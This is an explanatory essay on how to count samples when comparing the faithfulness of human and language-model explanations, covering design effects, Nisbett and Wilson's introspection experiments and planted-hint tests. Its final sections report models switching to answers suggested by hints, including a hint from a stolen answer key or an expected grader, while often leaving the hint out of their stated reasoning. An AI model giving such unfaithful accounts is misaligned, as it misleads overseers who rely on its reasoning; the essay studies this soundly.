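# One language model, many people: the unit of analysis in comparisons of human and machine faithfulness

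## Faithfulness experiments and the three ways to count one model's samples

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. When asked a question, it will usually give an answer and, on request, explain it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reports what influenced the answer. An explanation can sound sensible, and even be true, but still leave out the factor that decided the answer.

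Psychologists have studied the faithfulness of people's explanations since the 1970s. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, and some estimate a faithfulness gap, which is the difference between people and a model on the same faithfulness measure. A typical human study gives each of many people a few trials, while a typical model study draws hundreds or thousands of outputs, or samples, from one model. Before researchers can say how sure they are of a gap, they have to decide whether to count those samples as one respondent who answered many times, as many respondents, or as something else.

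### A planted hint

Suppose an experimenter asks a volunteer in which decade the Suez Canal opened and offers four choices, from the 1840s to the 1870s. The experimenter adds a note above the choices that a historian thinks it was the 1850s. The volunteer picks the 1850s and explains that she remembers the digging starting around then. The digging did start in 1859, but the canal opened in 1869. If she would have picked the 1860s without the note, the note changed her answer, and her explanation doesn't mention it.

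It is hard to find out what she would have picked, because she can see the question for the first time only once. Experimenters therefore often use a between-subject design, in which different people see different conditions, so one group gets the remark and another does not. In a within-subject design, the same person sees every condition. This gives each person her own baseline, but the first trial may affect the second.

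A model removes most of that risk. The experimenter can submit the question without the remark, clear the context (the text the model conditions on) and submit it again with the remark. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) counts this among the advantages of simulation: one entity can go through many experiments without one result influencing the next. Say the model picks the 1850s in 1 of 20 samples without the remark and in 15 of 20 with it, and 6 of those 15 explanations mention the historian. The acknowledgement rate, the share of hint-influenced answers whose explanation mentions the hint, is then roughly 40%. (Roughly, because one of the 15 would probably have landed on the 1850s anyway.)

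Real studies mix the two designs. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested how people and models judge whether someone has broken a rule when the rule's wording and purpose can conflict. Every participant judged 16 versions of the vignettes (within-subject) and saw either old vignettes from the open web or newly written ones (between-subject). The study included 115 people and 240 "separate instances" of each of four language models. Each instance fills a row in the data just as a person does, but it is questionable whether instances should be counted this way.

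### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is the thing that a statistical claim counts as one independent observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a playbook for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of an engineer who runs a network once and records a million packets. Because all the packets come from the same run, she has only one experimental unit, and a confidence interval that treats them as a million units will be far too narrow. Counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units is called pseudoreplication. The playbook's remedy is to count units at the level where the experiment independently redraws its conditions.

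In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse in studies of language models. The unit of observation is a single response to one question or stimulus. The experimental unit is the smallest entity that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which she draws her inference. If she averages 20 runs of each model into one score per model, her unit of analysis is the model, although she collected 20 observations from each. Lin compares this to a reading experiment, in which a participant who reads 40 sentences supplies 40 observations but still counts as one participant.

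Two imaginary towns illustrate why the level matters so much. In the first, everyone mentions a hint half the time, at random on each trial. In the second, half the residents always mention it and the other half never do. If a thousand residents of each town get one trial each, both towns score about 50%. On a second trial, about half the residents of the first town switch, and nobody in the second does. Only the second town has heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between individuals as opposed to variation from trial to trial. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures heterogeneity as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. With residents as the clusters, it is 0 in the first town and 1 in the second.

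Suppose a model mentions the hint in 10 of 20 samples. The samples could be like 20 answers from one resident of the first town, who tosses a coin each time, or like one answer from each of 20 residents of the second. The count would be the same in both cases, so we need some other basis for choosing between them.

### Three readings of the same outputs

The table sets out the three answers on offer, for a study that draws 20 samples on each of 100 items.

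| | Model as a person | Model as a population | Model as a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample is | a repeated trial of one individual | the answer of a separate respondent | a draw that helps to estimate a fixed probability |
| Sample size | 1 individual | up to 2,000 respondents | 100 items, each measured 20 times |
| The claim reaches | this one case, set beside other individuals | the people or characters that the respondents stand for | this model, at these settings, on items like these |
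| More sampling reduces | the noise in this individual's score | the error around the simulated crowd's average | the error in each item's probability |
| More sampling cannot reduce | ignorance of how other individuals differ | errors that all the respondents share | the error from having only 100 items |

The sample size runs from 1 to 2,000 on identical data, so the reasons for each reading deserve some care.

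**The model as a person.** One set of weights, the numbers learned in training, produces every output. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that all responses from one model version share parameters, training history and system-level constraints. Developers also train a fairly uniform character into their models. Lin (2024) cites findings in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that models trained this way have homogeneous personality profiles, high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism.

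Researchers were already working this way before anyone argued for it. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic experiments and analysed its responses much as psychologists analyse a person's. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each response, to zero so that each question had a single answer. They scored 12 vignettes as they would for one participant. The model got six right, and all 12 responses were ones a human might have given. But for more than 13,000 choices between gambles, they used a t-test with 29,134 degrees of freedom to report that the model performed worse than humans. Degrees of freedom that high come from counting gambles, since there was only one GPT-3.

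The explicit proposal came in July 2023, when Dillion, Tandon and colleagues wrote in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that "any given LLM can act as only a single participant". Their reason was mainly the lack of variation in a model's answers, rather than its single set of weights. Models learn from many people, they argued, but tend to collapse the diversity of judgments into one modal opinion, and they approximate averages better than variation. Counted as one participant, GPT-3.5 would be an unusual one, since in their own data its judgments across 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with the average human judgment.

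In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) accepted that one model is like one subject, and that researchers should no more generalise from a single network than psychologists would from a single person. They therefore built a population from each network. They switched off a random tenth of the network's units, kept that pattern fixed as one "individual", repeated this to make about 50 individuals, and tested them all on the same stimuli. On one test, which measured whether a model's probabilities track how typical an item is of its category, the intact models showed a stronger effect than their populations did. Unlike samples from an unaltered model, the 50 variants differ in the network itself. But the method requires access to the weights, and Roberts and colleagues say they do not know how closely such a group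 resembles a group of humans.

In his 2024 article, Lin rejects the single-participant claim as anthropomorphism. He argues that the same model can produce the viewpoint of a teenager, a pensioner or a specialist, depending on the prompt, and so has no single consistent mind to call a participant. This is a good objection to the idea that a model has one perspective, but a weaker objection to the counting argument, because one model still produces all the viewpoints. If it is wrong about some aspect of old age, all the pensioners it simulates will share the error.

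**The model as a population.** The opposite proposal is slightly older. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai 2023, first posted in August 2022) introduced the Turing Experiment, which requires a machine to simulate a representative sample of participants rather than pass for one person, as in Turing's original game. In one example, a prompt describes a Ms. Olson who must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the model fills in her verdict. Changing the title and surname creates a new participant. Aher and colleagues describe their work as concurrent with that of Argyle and colleagues, who prompted a model with demographic details so that it would stand for different subpopulations in a survey.

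This is more than a trick because millions of people who disagreed with one another wrote the training text. A model that predicts their text well has to represent some of that disagreement, so a name or a biography in the prompt may lead it to write like one group of those people.

The trouble begins when someone uses the simulated crowd's size. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write out the standard between-subject hypothesis as

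$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s_1] > \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s_2],$$

where $Y$ is the response and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two versions of the scenario, such as one with a hint and one without. The expectations belong to a human population, and the usual statistics assume that the data are independent draws from it. Ten thousand simulated respondents pin down the model's own two averages very precisely. They do nothing to bring those averages closer to the human ones, and Hullman and colleagues argue that evidence of a good match in one setting cannot rule out systematic bias in the next. Aher and colleagues ran into a shared error of just this kind. When they asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, most of the participants simulated by newer models gave the exact figure. A crowd's average is wise because its members err independently, and these did not.

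To treat 20 samples on each of 100 items as 20 respondents who each answered 100 questions, the researcher also has to decide which outputs belong to the same respondent. If every output came from a fresh context and an identical prompt format, that grouping is arbitrary, because the seventh sample on one item is no more closely related to the seventh sample on another item than to the eighth. The grouping needs something that ties one respondent's answers together, such as a name, a biography or a shared conversation.

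**The model as a distribution.** This reading starts from what the program computes. For each prompt, at given settings, there is a set of probabilities over outputs, and sampling is a way of finding out what they are. Aher and colleagues, for all their simulated participants, use this reading too. When a prompt $s$ permits only the completions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, they skip the sampling and read the probabilities off the model:

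$$p_i = \frac{p(s\,c_i)}{\sum_{j} p(s\,c_j)}.$$

These are the shares that infinitely many simulations would produce. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities could likewise calculate the exact shares for the four decades in the Suez question. But she has to estimate the acknowledgement rate by sampling, because countless different explanations could mention or omit the historian. She can reduce the sampling error in that estimate by drawing more samples. If the true rate on that item is 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 hint-influenced samples and about 1 point with 2,000.

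In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin points out that repeated completions in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but they are not independent in the way that different people's responses are, and counting them as people inflates the sample size. He concludes that models are neither individual participants nor populations, and that statistical frameworks built for either do not automatically apply to them. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* limits conclusions from such samples to the particular model sampled, with the same settings and a similar way of choosing prompts.

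The probabilities are fixed only for a given prompt wording, temperature and model version, and Lin's workflow paper warns that providers update models without notice. Even temperature zero does not guarantee a single answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. The lab traced the variation to how the computation handles batches of requests, and all 1,000 completions matched when it used software that removed the effect of batching. Some of a model's trial-to-trial variation therefore depends on the temperature the experimenter sets, and some can come from the server, and neither source has an obvious human counterpart.

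### What 2,000 outputs are worth

If the claim is about one model on questions of a certain kind, the items are the sample, and the outputs form clusters within them. Samples on the same item resemble each other: on some questions nearly every explanation mentions the hint, on others hardly any. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of a mean. Didenko and colleagues trace the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling, and it takes only a line to derive. Let there be $k$ items with $m$ samples each, a total variance of $\sigma^2$, and an intraclass correlation $\rho$. The part of the variance that lies between items, $\rho\sigma^2$, averages out only over the $k$ items. The remainder averages out over all $km$ outputs. So

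$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, $1 + (m-1) \times \mathrm{ICC}$. With $m = 20$ samples on each of 100 items and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.6 = 12.4$, so the 2,000 outputs carry as much information as about 161 independent ones.

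Further sampling of the same items barely helps. One sample per item would have been equivalent to 100 independent outputs, five per item to 147, and an unlimited number per item to $k/\rho$, about 167. Spreading the same 2,000 outputs over 200 items, ten to each, would be equivalent to about 312. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from a model fitted by Žatuchin, in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a coefficient of how well scores generalise from 0.347 to only 0.365.

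Some researchers already count this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training on narrow bad advice worsens a model's behaviour more widely. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference because generations from the same prompt are correlated. The main comparisons use 50 generations for each of eight standard questions. If we assume, for illustration, that the ICC there is also 0.6, those 400 outputs would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

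The correction depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the acknowledgement rate in the study with 100 items is 50% and every output is treated as hint-influenced, the naive standard error, which assumes the 2,000 outputs are independent, is 1.1 percentage points. For a claim about questions like these, the design effect raises it to 3.9. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the standard error falls to 0.7. The naive figure would be right only if each of the 2,000 outputs had come from its own freshly drawn question.

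Human experiments face the same problem with items. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives a warning by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. For example, two experimenters might hold opposite views on whether people handle nouns better than verbs, when there is no difference. If each tests many people on a handful of words, both can find significant support, because each has precisely measured the peculiarities of a few words. Such an experiment samples both words and people, and a claim about either population needs a large enough sample of it. A study of one model has many outputs and perhaps enough items, but only one model where a human experiment would have many people.

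The same formula shows how little that single entry can support. If the model is the cluster, then $k = 1$ and the ceiling of $k/\rho$ becomes $1/\rho$. If a tenth of the variance in mentioning hints lay between models, unlimited outputs from one model would be worth ten outputs from ten different models as evidence about language models in general. Estimating that share takes several models, so the outputs of one model cannot show whether it is a tenth or a half. Lin suggests using 20 or more models for stable estimates. When there are very few, he advises treating model-level results as descriptions of those models and basing any wider generalisation on items sampled from a defined population of questions.

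## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments: what a difference between groups says about one person

Human studies of faithfulness test many people, but most participants give only one answer in one condition. The best-known collection of such studies is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They reviewed earlier research, added a series of small experiments of their own, and argued that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible rather than by observing their own thinking.

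### Stockings, detergent and a cold teacher

In a shop, an interviewer posing as a consumer researcher asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them when the interviewer asked directly. A larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a position effect that nobody mentioned. Nisbett and Wilson found both effects by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

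The stockings study had no control group, so its baseline comes from symmetry. If position doesn't matter, each of four identical pairs should attract about a quarter of the choices. Another experiment manipulated the word pairs that 81 male students memorised, including some chosen to prompt particular answers in a later task. A man who had memorised "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues raised the share of men who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the men could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the cues, about a third of the men agreed that these had probably had an effect.

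In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) staged two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. Half the participants saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. Most people who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had lowered their ratings of these traits, and claimed instead that the traits had made them dislike him.

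### From the group to the person

The argument from results like these to an unfaithful explanation runs as follows:

1. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, apart from the cue.
2. The groups answer differently, so the cue changed some people's answers.
3. One person saw the cue, gave the target answer and left the cue out of his explanation.
4. Therefore his explanation is unfaithful.

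The last step doesn't follow, because the experimenter knows that the cue influenced some people but not which ones. Of every 20 men who said a target word after seeing its cue, as many as 10 might have said it anyway. A man who grew up with Tide in the house and says he named it because his mother uses it may be right. Likewise, a viewer who can't stand the cold teacher's accent in anyone may be right about why she disliked him.

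We can still work out how many people the cue must have moved. Take an invented experiment in which 20% of the control group and 60% of the treated group choose X. Each treated person has two possible answers, $Y_1$ with the influence and $Y_0$ without it, and the experimenter sees only $Y_1$. The share whom the influence moved to X is

$$P(Y_1 = X,\ Y_0 \neq X) = P(Y_1 = X) - P(Y_1 = X,\ Y_0 = X).$$

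The first term on the right is 60%. The second is the share who would choose X either way. It can't be more than 20%, because only 20% choose X without the influence, and it could be zero. So between 40% and 60% of the treated group were moved to X. These are the two extremes, with identical results for the experimenter:

| What a person would choose | Fewest people moved to X | Most people moved to X |
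|---|---|---|
| X either way | 20% | 0% |
| X only with the influence | 40% | 60% |
| X only without the influence | 0% | 20% |
| Something else either way | 40% | 20% |

The right-hand column requires contrary people, whom the influence drives away from X. Some shoppers, for example, will avoid whatever the assistant recommends.

Now suppose 30% of the treated group report the influence. If the influence moved 40% of the group and all the reports come from those people, then 10% were moved but didn't report it. If it moved 60% and all the reports come from the other 40%, then 60% were moved but didn't report it. The same three percentages are therefore consistent with anywhere from 10% to 60% of the group being moved without reporting it.

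The upper end of that range depends on people who did not choose X but still say the influence affected them. An interviewer who asks everyone may well get such answers. If all the reports come from people who chose X, half of the 60% who chose it reported the influence, so at most 30% were moved but did not report it. The acknowledgement rate then lies between 25%, if the reporters include everyone who would have chosen X anyway, and 75%, if they include none of them. Ruling out contrary people fixes the share moved at 40% but does not narrow this range. A million participants would give more precise estimates of the 20%, the 60% and the 30%, but the ranges would stay as wide as before.

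If nobody reports an influence, we don't need to know whom it moved to know that they all left it out. This makes the stockings result stronger than its simple design suggests. Suppose 40% of the shoppers chose the right-most pair and 10% the left-most, which fits the ratio in the paper. Position would then have moved at least 15% of the shoppers, or about eight of the 52, to the right-most pair. We can't identify those shoppers, but we know that none of them mentioned position, because nobody in the study did.

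The word-cue study is harder to interpret, because some men did report that the cues had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word by dividing the number of men who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of uncued men who gave the target from the number of cued men who did. This estimate is a lower bound. On average, 10% of uncued men and 20% of cued men gave the target, so the true number could be twice as large, which would halve the ratio. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight words. A ratio well over 100% suggests that some men reported an influence that never happened, but even a ratio of exactly 100% would not show that the men who reported an influence were the ones the cue had influenced.

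### Averages and null results

When the outcome is an amount rather than a choice, a few people can in principle produce the whole effect. In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a placebo and been told it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. The experimenters expected these participants to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more shock. The placebo group took four times as much current as the others, but only 3 of 12 said in the interview that they had blamed the pill. A typical participant said he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks.

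In a comment on Yvain's essay *the limits of introspection*, a reader asked whether the people who noticed such an influence could alone account for the difference between the groups. In the pill experiment, if the fourfold figure is an average and the nine who denied the influence took no more current than the comparison group, the other three must have averaged 13 times as much. That seems very unlikely, so the pill probably affected some of the nine as well. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about how much shock people will accept, as well as on the difference between the groups.

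Nisbett and Wilson also count it as an error when people report an influence that made no difference to the group. They had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the average emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

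We can infer less about individuals from a null result like this than from a large effect. If half of each group chooses X, the influence may have moved nobody, or it may have moved half the people towards X and the other half away. In the Updike study, the 86% could all have been right if the description lowered the impact for the other 14% by about six times as much as it raised it for the 86%. This is hard to believe. The more natural conclusion is that many of the 86% were wrong, although the group averages alone cannot show that any particular person was.

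### The charge that the design rigs the answer

Smith and Miller replied in the same journal in 1978, arguing among other things that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies participants access to it. The word-cue study shows how this might happen. The effect of a cue is a difference between men who saw it and men who didn't, and each man was in only one condition. A man who saw the cue could observe his own thoughts perfectly and still not know what he would have said without it. The experimenter doesn't know this either, but she can compare the two groups.

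Smith and Miller also argued that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because wrong explanations count as evidence that people have no access to their mental processes, while correct ones count as lucky uses of a sound theory. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess. But near the end of their paper, they write that people who beat observers do so because they know their own history, attention and intentions, not because they can observe the process. If that explanation is always available, Smith and Miller are right, because no result could count as evidence of access.

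A third complaint concerned motive. Smith and Miller suspected that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was partly meant to rescue attribution theory, which Nisbett and others had used to explain the shock experiment. The theory says that people act on the causes to which they attribute their feelings. In several experiments, participants behaved as the theory predicted but did not report making the attributions. Nisbett and Wilson's answer was that even if the experimenters were wrong about the process, something about the manipulation produced the difference in behaviour, and the participants did not mention it.

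Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, restates the complaint about design by describing the "ideal conditions" for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter uses a between-subject design with deception and asks people to identify what she manipulated. When they fail, she can conclude that they do not understand the causes of their own behaviour.

This advice is almost certainly a parody, though it is written as if by a supporter of Nisbett and Wilson. In *Brief Vita*, his list of publications, Birnbaum gives "Sue Doe Nihm" as a pseudonym, so he wrote this "response to Birnbaum and Stegner" himself. He labels Nihm's first paper, on a "polynomial law of sensation", as satire. That law fits any data perfectly because the polynomial always has as many coefficients as there are stimuli. Detterman and Reed (1977) joined in with *The Polynomial Law*, which proposed renaming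 it the "Nihm-Witt law of just enough numbers". The 1984 recipe seems to be a similar joke about a method that cannot fail.

### What survives of the thesis

The joke is fair to some of the experiments but not to others. The pill study did rely on deception, and a participant would have had to work out a fairly complicated theory to give the expected answer. The shoppers had a much easier task, because the interviewer named the factor and asked whether it could have affected them. Someone who has seen only one arrangement of the stockings can't know what she would have chosen from another. That would justify answering "I don't know" or "perhaps", but virtually all of them said no. Their denial was also a claim about causes, and they had no better evidence for it than for the opposite.

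Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They also concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, because the critical stimulus may often have been necessary for the response but not sufficient. And they admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about which stimuli would affect people were no better than the participants' reports, so this choice may not have biased the results much.

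A philosopher's reassessment, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper who remembers comparing the knit of the stockings may describe her deliberation correctly without knowing why the last pair looked finer. This is a good defence of introspection, but a weaker defence of the faithfulness of her explanation, which still leaves out the position of the stockings.

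The comparison with observers is the most interesting part of the defence, partly because it makes no claims about individuals. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw a file, guessed how each detail would affect their own judgment of someone. The experimenters averaged the reports, the guesses and the actual effects, and correlated these averages across the details.

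| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers and the observers were both accurate about intelligence, for which everyone knows what ought to matter. The observers' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were close to useless and resembled what a stranger would have guessed.

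Here the effect and the report are both group averages, so comparing them requires no inference from the group to one person. But each correlation is based on only five details, however many women took part. If we treat those five as a sample of the details that might appear in such a file, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The women could have had excellent insight into how most details affect sympathy and still have produced that figure. Smith and Miller reanalysed this experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

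*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the similarity between participants and observers confounds the comparison. In the intelligence judgment, for example, a reader who observed her own reasoning and an observer with a sound theory would both give the right answer, so their agreement can't show how the reader reached her answer. Agreement on a wrong answer is more informative, because it is hard to see why accurate introspection would reproduce a stranger's mistakes. Researchers spent much of the next decade comparing participants with observers. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that the effort ended in a stalemate and quotes the psychologist Peter White's 1987 verdict that the original proposal was untestable.

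### When the influence and the report belong to the same person

Some experiments don't use a second group. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several different ways. Most could not find the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

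Each participant had spent minutes failing to solve the problem before the hint, which provides a baseline for that person. There is therefore little doubt that the hint helped most of those who solved the problem just after it. Slightly less than a third of them said so, even under persistent questioning. Maier also showed some participants a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. This casts doubt even on the reports of those who correctly credited the real hint, since they too may have named it because it seemed plausible.

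Goethals and Reckman (1973) measured how individual people's opinions changed. They recorded high-school students' views on busing pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students in groups of three like-minded people, plus a confederate who argued persistently for the other side. Opinions shifted sharply, and most of the students who had supported busing now opposed it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check them. Students in a control group remembered theirs well, but those who had been in the discussions misremembered theirs as much closer to their new opinions. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind. Before-and-after measurement shows whose opinion changed and what that person said about it, though it doesn't prove that the discussion caused each student's shift.

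Researchers have also studied how clinical psychologists and stockbrokers weigh evidence. They gave each expert a series of patients or stocks to assess, estimated from the judgments how much weight the expert gave each piece of information, and compared those weights with the ones the expert claimed to use. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead that almost all the studies found some correspondence, and called it almost the only evidence they could find of accurate self-report. They attributed it to training. A stockbroker who has learned how to value a share can recite the rules without observing himself at work, and might describe another stockbroker's weights equally well. Together, the studies that measure influence and report in one person suggest that self-reports are more accurate than the shop experiments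 imply, at least for trained judgments, but they don't show how the accurate reports came about.

### Running both conditions

Each of these designs has to deal with people's memory of what they did before. Maier could not give people the problem again as if they had never solved it. Goethals and Reckman asked about busing a second time, but the students' memory of their first answer had changed along with their opinion. The studies of stockbrokers avoid the difficulty by using many different stocks and estimating the influence of a factor such as earnings from the pattern across them. Johansson and colleagues avoid it with choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person has just chosen. A shopper who judged the same stockings in a second order might remember her first choice and stick to it, or notice the order and correct for it.

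An experimenter can clear a language model's context between conditions, as with the Suez question, and so estimate how often it chooses X on each question with and without the hint, which is impossible with a shopper. How much she can learn from these rates about a particular answer depends on how they vary from question to question. Suppose that over 100 questions a model chooses X 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with one. On 40 of the questions, the model might never choose X without the hint and always choose it with the hint, while the hint makes no difference on the rest. She would then know which answers the hint had changed and could check the explanation given with each.

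But the rates might instead be 20% and 60% on every question. In 20 hinted samples of one question, she would expect 12 to choose X, and the hint would account for between 8 and 12 of them. These are the same bounds as for the treated group, but here they apply to one question put to one model. She can collect more samples without the hint, but she can't learn from them what any of those 12 answers would have been without it.

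## Planted-hint tests: resampling one model on the same question

Researchers who test a model's faithfulness usually run both conditions on the same question and take a changed answer as a sign that the hint changed it. The procedure is short:

1. Submit a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option as the target, add a hint that points to it, submit the question in a fresh context, and record the answer and the explanation.
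3. Keep the case if the answer with the hint is the target and the answer without it was something else. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Decide whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of kept cases that pass step 4. The explanation is usually the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer.

The approach dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length with six kinds of hint. They reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

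### Twelve models and 10,276 switches

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU (a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects) and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Young ran each model on each question once without a hint and once with each category of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs.

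Five of the hints add text saying that a Stanford professor favours the target, that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation, that a metadata tag lists it as the answer, that the automated grader expects it, or that someone found it by breaking into the answer key. The sixth moves the target to the top of the list. It is the hint most like the stockings experiment, but it changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the rates because it adds no words for a text classifier to detect. The table shows the other five, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.

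| Hint | Switched cases | Acknowledged, all cases pooled | Acknowledged, average of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 34.2% |
| Professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Metadata tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 73.8% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 72.9% |

A switched case is one model changing its answer to the target on one question under one hint. The 3,232 cases in the last row therefore come from at most 498 questions and 12 models. None is a repeated sample, because Young ran each combination once.

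Pooling the cases gives more weight to models that follow hints more often. Suppose one model switches on 400 questions and acknowledges the hint on 90% of them, while another switches on 100 and acknowledges it on 40%. The pooled rate is 80%, but the average of the two models is 65%. In general, if model $m$ switches $n_m$ times and acknowledges the hint in a share $r_m$ of those cases, then

$$\frac{\sum_m n_m r_m}{\sum_m n_m} = \bar r + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(n, r)}{\bar n}.$$

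The pooled rate is higher than the average model's rate when the models that switch most also acknowledge the hint most often. This happened with the unauthorised-access hint, where the pooled rate is 6.5 points higher. With the professor hint, the models that switched most acknowledged it less often, and the pooled rate is 3.3 points lower than the average model's. Both rates are correct, but the pooled rate describes a randomly chosen switch, while the average describes a randomly chosen model from these 12.

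The choice matters even more for the uncertainty. If we treat the 3,232 cases as independent, the standard error of the 79.4% is 0.7 percentage points. If we treat the 12 models as the sample, the standard error of the 72.9% is 5.6 points, because the models' rates range from 42.5% to 98.1%. Even 5.6 points is probably too small for a claim about reasoning models in general, since the 12 include two models each from DeepSeek, Qwen and the research institute AI2.

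The difference between hints is much better supported. All 12 models acknowledged the unauthorised-access hint more often than the hint about their own earlier answer, though for one of them the difference was only half a point. If the two hints were equally easy to acknowledge and the models were independent, all 12 would differ in the same direction about once in 2,000 studies. Each model is compared with itself, so the large differences between models don't interfere with the comparison. But Young used a single wording for each hint. The hint about the earlier answer also included an instruction to reason independently, while the unauthorised-access hint included an instruction to use the information. The 12 models may be responding to those instructions as much as to the kind of hint.

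Across all five hints, the models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that swayed them. These totals depend on which hints a model tends to follow. Weighting the five hints equally lowers DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 74.6% and moves OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from second place to fifth. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that swayed it and 24.2% of the professor hints. Its overall score of 68.3% describes its behaviour under neither hint, though anyone who read the model as a person would take the score to mean moderate candour.

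### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young also ran a second classifier, which searched the explanations for phrases such as "professor said" and used three other models to classify those without a match. It put the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, while Sonnet 4 put it at 53.9%. Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so it rejected explanations that mentioned the professor and then claimed to reach the answer independently. Nearly all the explanations therefore mentioned the professor, and about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

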